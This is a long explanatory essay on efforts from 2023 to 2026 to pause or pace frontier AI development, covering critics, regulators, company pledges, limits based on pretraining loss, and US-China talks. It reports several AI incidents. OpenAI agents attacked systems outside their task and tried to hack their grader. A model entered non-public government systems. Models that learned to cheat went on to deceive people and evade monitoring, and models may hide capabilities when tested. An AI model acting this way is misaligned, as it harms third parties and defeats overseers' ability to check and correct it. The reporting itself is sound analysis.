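Critics objected within days. On 31 March the investor David Sacks, who later advised President Trump on AI, said of AI development on the All-In podcast, "I think things are going to speed up." Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quoted Daniel Petre, another technology investor, as saying there was "no way" that China or Russia would stop even if the American companies did. In an interview published on 3 April, Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, said that enforcing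 a moratorium worldwide would be impossible (TUM 2023).

The same day, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Reuters that he didn't think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges", and asked whether every country would agree to stop. Three days later Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, opposed a pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. Schmidt thought people might be understating AI's dangers and feared a "race to the bottom", but he preferred to let the industry "try to get its act together". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he wouldn't comply with the letter.

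On 7 April the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, held an online talk, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng said that asking laboratories to slow down "just doesn't seem practical or implementable" when companies and countries are competing. He thought the only thing worse would be for governments to pass a law requiring it. LeCun called delaying research "a new wave of obscurantism" that would deprive people of the knowledge they needed to make AI safer. He also thought it was too early to design safeguards for human-level AI, just as nobody could design seat belts before there were cars.

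The longest arguments appeared that September, in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who worry about AI. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expected a worldwide pause to be out of reach, because each country would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating. A pause in only some countries would do harm in three ways:

- Safety researchers would be stuck testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4.
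- Chips would keep improving, so capabilities would jump when the pause ended, leaving little time to find and fix problems.
- Research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

Matthew Barnett, another contributor, was more worried about a pause that never ended. He argued that a temporary halt would tend to continue because nobody could prove a new system safe. He cited Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power in 2011, which became a permanent exit. Because training would get cheaper every year, he thought holding AI back for more than a few decades would probably take a worldwide police state, though he admitted he was uncertain.

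| Who and when (2023) | Prediction | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, 31 March | Development will speed up | Will not | Borne out |
| Gasser, 3 April | Enforcing a worldwide moratorium is impossible | Cannot | Not tested |
| Gates, 3 April | A pause by one group won't solve the problem | Cannot | Not tested |
| Schmidt, 6 April | A pause will benefit China | Would backfire | Not tested |
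| Ng, 7 April | A voluntary pause is impractical, and a legal one would be terrible policy | Cannot, and would backfire | Not tested |
| LeCun, 7 April | A delay would cost knowledge that makes AI safer | Would backfire | Not tested |
| Belrose, September | A worldwide pause is very unlikely | Will not | Borne out so far |
| Belrose, September | A pause would make catastrophe more likely | Would backfire | Not tested |
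| Barnett, September | A pause of many decades would need a police state | Would backfire | Not tested |

### What the developers did next

In the six months after the letter, no company released a model better than GPT-4. Google released PaLM 2 in May, and in July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, all of them weaker. Altman said in mid-April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Based on public releases alone, the industry might have seemed to be complying.

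Google did not pause after the letter. It announced on 10 May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, its next generation of models, and in December it reported that the largest one beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. OpenAI's delay in training GPT-5, if Altman described it accurately, was not a response to the letter, and outsiders had no way to check it. By November 2023 he was saying that the company had begun work on GPT-5.

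Musk had set up xAI on 9 March, two weeks before the date on the letter, and he announced the company publicly in July. The letter left its followers free to train models up to GPT-4's level, and xAI's first model, Grok, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4. But Musk signed the letter and spent the proposed pause building a competitor, which hardly suggests that the others would have held back. Within two years, xAI had probably used more than 10^26 operations to train Grok 3.

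Sacks was eventually right. Another company took 11 months to overtake GPT-4, but by late 2026 METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The letter's failure is only weak evidence that a pause was impossible. The letter described two ways to get one, a voluntary halt by companies and a government moratorium, and neither got a serious attempt. None of the leading companies offered to stop if the others did. No government with a leading developer on its territory proposed a moratorium, and the White House instead asked companies for voluntary commitments in July 2023. If an open letter had only a 3% chance of producing a pause when one was possible, its failure should raise an observer's confidence that a pause was impossible from 50% to only about 51%.

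There were good reasons to put the letter's chances so low. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to do most of the pausing, did not sign. OpenAI's agreement mattered most, but it also had the most to lose, because its competitors could have kept training models up to the GPT-4 level while it stood still. And in March 2023 no government had any way to check whether companies had paused. The first American requirement to report large training runs came seven months later.

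Ng thought that companies wouldn't pause voluntarily and that governments shouldn't force them to, which left no way to pause that he would accept. The first claim is a prediction, and the second is mostly a judgement about policy. Someone who accepts the first and rejects the second will conclude that the signatories needed a law, which they asked for as a fallback.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

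While critics were explaining that a pause couldn't work, one regulator stopped the best-known AI product in one country. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which allows regulators to impose temporary limits and heavy fines. The Garante had four main complaints:

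- OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models.
- It didn't properly tell people how it was using their data.
- ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about real people.
- OpenAI didn't check users' ages, so young children could use ChatGPT.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI published clearer information about how it used data, gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

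The block applied to a product, not to AI development. OpenAI could still train models in the United States, people in Italy could get round the block with software that hid their location, and the case concerned only privacy. But it refutes the broadest form of the fatalist claim, that governments are powerless against AI companies. A national authority used an existing law and a credible threat of fines to get the leading developer to withdraw its product in a day and change it in a month.

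Ng made nearly the same point in his talk with LeCun during Italy's block of ChatGPT. He argued that AI was less dangerous than an escaped virus because governments could make companies shut down their servers relatively quickly. He was probably right. Since he accepted that a government could stop a company within its reach, his objection to a pause rested on competition between companies and countries.

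### Would a pause have backfired?

Schmidt was probably right that a pause would "benefit China" a little, but wrong if he meant that it would have ended the US lead. If only American companies had paused, Chinese developers would have gained up to six months on them. DeepSeek took 21 months from GPT-4's release to match it, so a lead of that size would have shrunk to about 15 months. The letter's organisers had predicted that six months was too short for others to catch up, and the record supports them, because even Google took 11 months to overtake GPT-4. Schmidt preferred to let the industry organise itself, but when this was tried, companies kept the easy promises and weakened the ones that would have held them back.

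Belrose's argument about a jump in capabilities is much stronger for a long pause than for the six-month pause the letter called for. She assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty, but only 15% greater after six months. Better methods would add more if researchers kept developing them. If methods improve two- to sixfold a year, six months of progress gives a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, or 1.6 to 2.8 when combined with the extra computing power. That would have been a noticeable jump, but much smaller than the nearly 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

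The American export controls offer some support for her prediction that research would move abroad. She expected illegal laboratories to use training hardware in countries that hadn't paused. Chinese companies got around the controls in much the same way, by renting chips in Malaysia, and a pause that didn't cover rented chips would have had the same weakness. She also expected developers to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example with smaller models that used their parameters more efficiently. Compute thresholds ran into this problem even when no one was trying to exploit them.

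Barnett's worry becomes serious if powerful AI needs little compute. Based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he suggested that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations. That would take about 320 H100s for 90 days, so a government trying to prevent it would have to watch many small data centres instead of a few dozen enormous ones. Ordinary regulation can also hold a technology back for a long time without a police state. American utilities, for example, started almost no nuclear plants between the late 1970s and the 2010s, though a reactor is far harder to hide than a few hundred chips.

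Unlike most of the critics, Barnett thought long-lasting control might well happen. He saw a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end that would be strong enough to delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. No such restrictions existed by December 2026, but he gave no deadline.

### What would anyone have done with the time?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea had "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that the models of the day couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human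 psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He described the models of 2026 as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

Others had made parts of this argument in 2023. Belrose pointed out that safety research before GPT-3 had been mostly theory and had produced little. The economist Robin Hanson asked why anyone should design controls before knowing how future systems would fail. Bailey (2023) quoted Hanson with approval in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* and added that the signatories were demanding nearly perfect foresight.

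Amodei's argument is persuasive about laboratory research. The incidents that changed his mind involved groups of AI agents attacking computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and GPT-4 could not have done that. Even if a six-month pause in 2023 had delayed everything since then by six months, it would have given researchers more time with weak models, not with the capable ones they can now learn from.

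The argument is much weaker about institutions, which were half of what the signatories wanted. They asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research. Most of these depend little on how capable the models are. Legislators, inspectors and auditors need months or years to get set up, and Scher and Thiergart thought that most methods of verifying an agreement would take years of research. An early start would have helped with all of that, even if researchers could learn little about deception from GPT-4.

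In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that rules written in 2023 and 2024 risked imposing pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers, because it wasn't yet clear what form those dangers would take. The 10^26 threshold is evidence for his argument, since a few years later it missed some of the best models. But officials can change a number in a rule far more quickly than they can build an agency that knows how to inspect a data centre, and in the United States nobody used those years to build one with lasting powers.

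Amodei also has an interest in the answer, because if a pause made no sense in 2023, Anthropic did nothing wrong by racing to catch up with OpenAI that year. His position on a full stop has not changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Schmidt made a similar argument in April 2023.

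Six months would not have been long enough to set up the institutions in any case. The signatories wanted outside audits to start in 2023, but the leading American developers made a general commitment to them only in the White House accord. Its deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December 2026, three years and nine months after the letter. At that pace, a pause long enough to finish the work would have needed seven extensions. Each would have given the companies another reason to object and Barnett another reason to doubt that the pause would ever end.

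## Did the leading companies slow down in 2026?

By 6 December, the leading companies had not slowed down in any way that outsiders could measure. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had not backed the 2023 call for a pause, now said they supported a plan to slow AI development, but their models kept improving quickly. One leading model was off the market for 18 days, only because the US government ordered it.

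### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in the second week of June 2026. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic kept from most customers because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was ordered on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying, since a company that doesn't know its customers' nationality can't cut off only the foreign ones.

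The government used export controls, which it also uses to restrict chip sales to China, and cited "national security authorities". American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which probably explains why the order covered Anthropic's staff. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that let companies volunteer their models for up to a month of government vetting before release.

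Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the Commerce Department didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press.

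The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

Like Italy's block on ChatGPT, the order took effect quickly but did not restrict training, so Anthropic could keep building its next model. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not follow such a process.

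### From a staff petition to a plan

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have signed. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

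The signatories had far more power than most of those who signed the 2023 letter. They included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But they asked for much less than the 2023 signatories, who wanted a halt within weeks. The employees wanted the option of slowing down later, and their signatures did not commit their companies to anything.

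In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wants to slow down, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is the first premise of the fatalists' argument. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, said in his own comment that he thought pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

The next push came from an accident that became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. A large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task. METR published an investigation on 26 August. Amodei described the agents as sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the "grader", the system that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei thought that a similar group with greater abilities could be catastrophic, and that within 6 to 12 months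 such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He said other companies, including his own, had had similar but milder incidents.

That was one of his two reasons for publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The other was recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation faster. He believed this had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. His plan had three steps:

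1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with proper attention to checking compliance.

Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed the plan that day, but only the first step was binding, and only Anthropic had committed to it. The second step requires companies to act together, and Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law.

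Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The slowdown needed depends on how close those levels are. If they are one year away at the present pace, gaining one more year would mean halving the pace, and gaining two would mean cutting it to a third. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, so halving it would only return the company to its speed of 2024 and 2025, which people didn't consider slow at the time.

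### What the companies did after September

The table compares what the leading companies said with what they did. The accord in the table is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Company | What its leaders said | What it did by 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei called for slower progress | Took in METR's evaluators, published data on its pretraining, signed the accord, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
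| OpenAI | Altman endorsed Amodei's plan, then limits common to all developers | Published data on its pretraining, signed the accord, released GPT-6.2 |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the plan | Signed the accord |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Musk endorsed the plan | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Meta AI's chief scientist signed the July statement | Signed the accord |

The companies have become more open, but that does not mean they have slowed down. OpenAI gave away information that its competitors could use, and Anthropic did the same 12 days later. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it reported that the model had completed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance work, to a professional standard. Its September model, Opus 5.5, had completed about 21%.

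These releases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they seem. By 12 September, developers had already done much of the work on a model released in early November. They could still have delayed the release, which would have been the simplest way to show they were sincere, though an expensive one. The releases are also incomplete evidence, because by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models that they had not released.

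Outside tests found no slowdown either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published by METR staff on 20 November, evaluates public models on skills that matter for AI research. METR staff also said that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report of the results. METR rates a task by how long people need to finish it, and the length of task that the best models can complete had been doubling every four months. The updated plot includes much longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

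Models did worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for pacing because automated research is what Amodei fears most, and choosing what to research takes judgement. But OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them in October, twice the share in March.

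A test probably could not have detected a slowdown so soon. Twelve weeks passed between Amodei's essay and 6 December. If the length of tasks models can manage doubles every four months, it would grow to 1.6 times its starting value in that time, or 1.3 times at half that speed. METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's speed-up was larger than that difference, so a modest slowdown that began in September could have gone unnoticed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

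### Can the companies agree on what to limit?

A common limit requires a common measure, and compute is a poor one because most of the 2026 Claude models fell under the American compute threshold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November to use pretraining loss instead, and published OpenAI's own figures.

To measure loss, a developer gives the raw model text that was not in its training data. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and the loss for that token is −ln *p*. The model's loss is the average over the whole text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two carry the same information, and lower is better for both.

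GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the right token a probability of about 41% on average (a geometric mean). Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a probability of about 50%, but he wrote that he didn't know what those capabilities would be.

The common limits Pachocki proposed would be based on loss and other measurements. Before crossing the first limit, developers would have to reach a milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then set another limit. According to Mowshowitz, Altman called Pachocki's article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree to common limits.

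On 4 December Kaplan replied for Anthropic. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them.

The most important problem with a limit based on pretraining loss is that it doesn't account for what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which trains it with rewards. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese column on the dispute, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 140. A limit based on loss would have treated all three the same.

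OpenAI's data support the same point more strongly. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the main exception. If the signatories of 2023 had got their pause and defined "more powerful than GPT-4" by loss, developers could still have built something like GPT-5.2 without breaking the rule. The data may overstate the problem, because Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, with a big drop by GPT-6.2, so a limit based on loss would restrict developers much more now than it would have then.

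Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside, by training in a way that worsens the loss without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which they say is surely possible to build. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which contains Z, so it would look weaker than it was.

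He still worries that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or practice settings with built-in rewards. It says there is evidence that flawed environments, in which a model can earn the reward without doing what the designers wanted, contributed to some of the recent incidents. 极客慢生活 recalls an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. This resembles Belrose's prediction that capabilities would jump after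 a pause.

Even without cheating, companies can't directly compare their loss figures. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose, with invented figures, that two equally good models both have a total loss of 120 on the same page of text. If one cuts the page into 133 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.71, and the second is almost inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Measuring loss per letter of the same text would remove most of this difference, but it would require a large body of text that no company had trained on.

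A naive limit would therefore have constrained Anthropic before OpenAI, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike it. But much of Kaplan's evidence comes from OpenAI's models, so this motive doesn't weaken his case. Pachocki had already anticipated much of that case. Larsen and colleagues count four difficulties that he named himself, including comparison between laboratories and progress outside pretraining.

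Kaplan wants to track three more things alongside loss: how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure reliably. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested, and a model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do. A raw model that has only learned to predict text is much less likely to do that. Because the two kinds of measure fail in different ways, there is good reason to use both. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other proposals for pacing, and that it could be part of a better set of rules.

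As of 6 December, the companies were still discussing what to measure, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had committed to a numerical limit.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. All three are reasons to think a pause undesirable. The first might also be a reason to think it infeasible, if he means that those states would refuse to stop, but he doesn't develop the point there. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". So he thinks one company could stop, but that doing so at present would be a mistake.

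Amodei's support for a pacing agreement is in some tension with his view that a pause is infeasible. Both need a measure, a limit, inspectors and some way to bring in rivals who would rather not join, and a pause sets the limit at the present level. If the world can enforce slow growth, it can probably enforce no growth for a while. The two differ mainly in that companies and countries give up much less by slowing down than by stopping, so they are more likely to agree to it. That makes a pause harder to negotiate than pacing, but it does not make it infeasible.

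He proposed that a federal law should have at least five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
- They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people setting the pace.
- The law would provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

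*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's conditions that states should stay free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

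Anthropic's strategy limits how far it can slow down on its own. Amodei concedes that the "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company's safety practices, works better if that company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. He thinks Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that others then join both races.

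### Regulatory capture and the bills in Congress

David Sacks, who had predicted in 2023 that AI development would speed up, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was advising President Trump on AI at the time. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. Sacks made the accusation almost a year before Amodei called for pacing, but it applies just as well to the new proposals. Amodei complains that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and capture.

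Sacks's charge fits Amodei's proposals for audits better than his proposals for limits. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, unless the law exempts it. Amodei also argued that coordinated pacing would let the leading developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which supports the charge. But a limit on capability would bind the leaders first. A company a year behind could keep training until it reached the limit, so Anthropic and OpenAI would lose some of their lead. And a company that wanted a law for its own protection would usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposed both.

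Congress had three major proposals before it on 4 December, when the newsletter Transformer compared them. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
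- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. This is close to the licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor called infeasible in 2023.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

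Any of the three would give the government the legal power to block a model, which Anthropic had asked for in June when export controls made Fable 5 unavailable. According to Transformer, only the SAFE AI Act addresses the rate of progress, which Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis said in September they wanted to slow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it on the first day of 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Amodei feared that a group of AI agents could take over the internet after 6 to 12 months, and even the 12 months would end in September 2027.

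## Have rival governments agreed on any limits?

Rival governments have not agreed on any limit to how powerful an AI model may be. By 6 December 2026, the United States and China had opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about accidents. Their presidents had also reportedly agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these steps slows AI development. Even the strictest bill in Congress could not substitute for an international agreement, because American law has little power over developers in China.

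### Claims that it was already too late

The first claims that states could not coordinate on AI were about autonomous weapons, which the UN describes as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In July 2015 AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on these weapons, and more than 20,000 people eventually signed it. The following month the writer James Poulos replied, in The Week's *Why it's too late to prevent the robot apocalypse*, that robotics had gone so far that "mere warnings or even laws can't stop what's next".

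Poulos pointed out that a robot doesn't have to be a weapon to do harm. Anyone could use free software to send a swarm of small civilian robots into a flight path. He concluded that the only sure way to keep robots out of war was to shut down robotics, which he said would not happen. He was right that it would not happen, but he set too high a standard for a law, because a ban can be worthwhile even if a few people break it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997 without shutting down the chemical industry.

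The arms-control scholar Edward Geist argued in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016) that the race was well under way because military funding and AI research had been connected for decades. He also argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, because those systems don't choose or attack targets themselves. He still thought people could manage the race and limit it. He wanted researchers to watch for new AI weapons and to hold "Track II" talks, which are informal meetings between experts from rival countries, because these could lay the groundwork for later arms-control agreements.

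Researchers meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 drew up a list of principles, one of which was that states should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, quotes the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman's reply: "There's a difference between it 'should' be avoided and 'can' it be avoided". Selman called the second question much harder and hoped countries would discuss it as they had discussed atomic and biological weapons. Dan Weld of the University of Washington explained to Conn why agreeing that a race should be avoided achieves so little. Each side can say that it isn't racing, only making its own weapons more accurate, and that there would be no race if the other side relaxed.

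Some experts disputed the idea of a race itself. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that countries that believe they are in a race will rush out unsafe systems, and that this is a greater danger than falling behind. On this view, repeating that a race is unstoppable makes it harder to stop.

### What governments have signed or said

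Agreements between states differ greatly in how much they require. In the table below, a talk is a meeting that produces no agreed text, a declaration is a shared statement that creates no legal duty, a channel is a standing arrangement for passing on information, and a binding rule is a legal obligation.

| When | What governments did | Who took part | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Declaration |
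| May 2024 | Talks on AI in Geneva | US and China | Talk |
| November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear decisions | US and China | Declaration |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on AI | About 60 countries, but not the US or the UK | Declaration |
| September 2026 | First session of a new AI dialogue | US and China | Talk |
| September 2026 | Agreement to set up an AI incident channel | US and China | Channel, without public rules |
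| November 2026 | Understanding in Shenzhen on military decisions | US and China | Talk, since no text exists |
| November 2026 | Two more years to draft a text on autonomous weapons | Members of a UN weapons convention | Talk |

No agreement between rival governments is binding, but friendly states have gone further. The EU's 27 members share the AI Act, and in September 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which is binding on countries that ratify it. The convention largely exempts research on systems not yet in use, so it wouldn't limit the training of new models. China has not signed it.

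The Bletchley Declaration came out of a summit that the British government held in November 2023. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together and keep meeting. They also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The declaration was the first statement about such dangers that both the United States and China signed, but the signatories did not promise to stop doing anything.

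In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks devoted to AI, but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But the United States had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022, and neither president is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

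Support then weakened even for general declarations. At the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries including China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security. The refusal is evidence that two close allies disagreed about what to sign, which is a different problem from distrust between rivals.

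### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments next held official talks on AI 28 months after Geneva. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials saying that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, which is a reason to talk even if neither side wants limits.

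On 20 September in Manhattan, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for reporting AI incidents. The two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI as one of the eight items. The governments agreed to set up the dialogue, hold another exchange in November, and create "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They settled little else, and Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

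An incident channel could still be useful. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing could easily take it for an American attack, and a quick warning might prevent a crisis. For that to work, a government must learn about the incident from the company, judge it serious enough to report, and be believed. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning.

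The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It limited no weapons, and the two countries first agreed to cap their long-range nuclear missiles nine years later. A channel can come before limits, but it is weak evidence that limits will follow.

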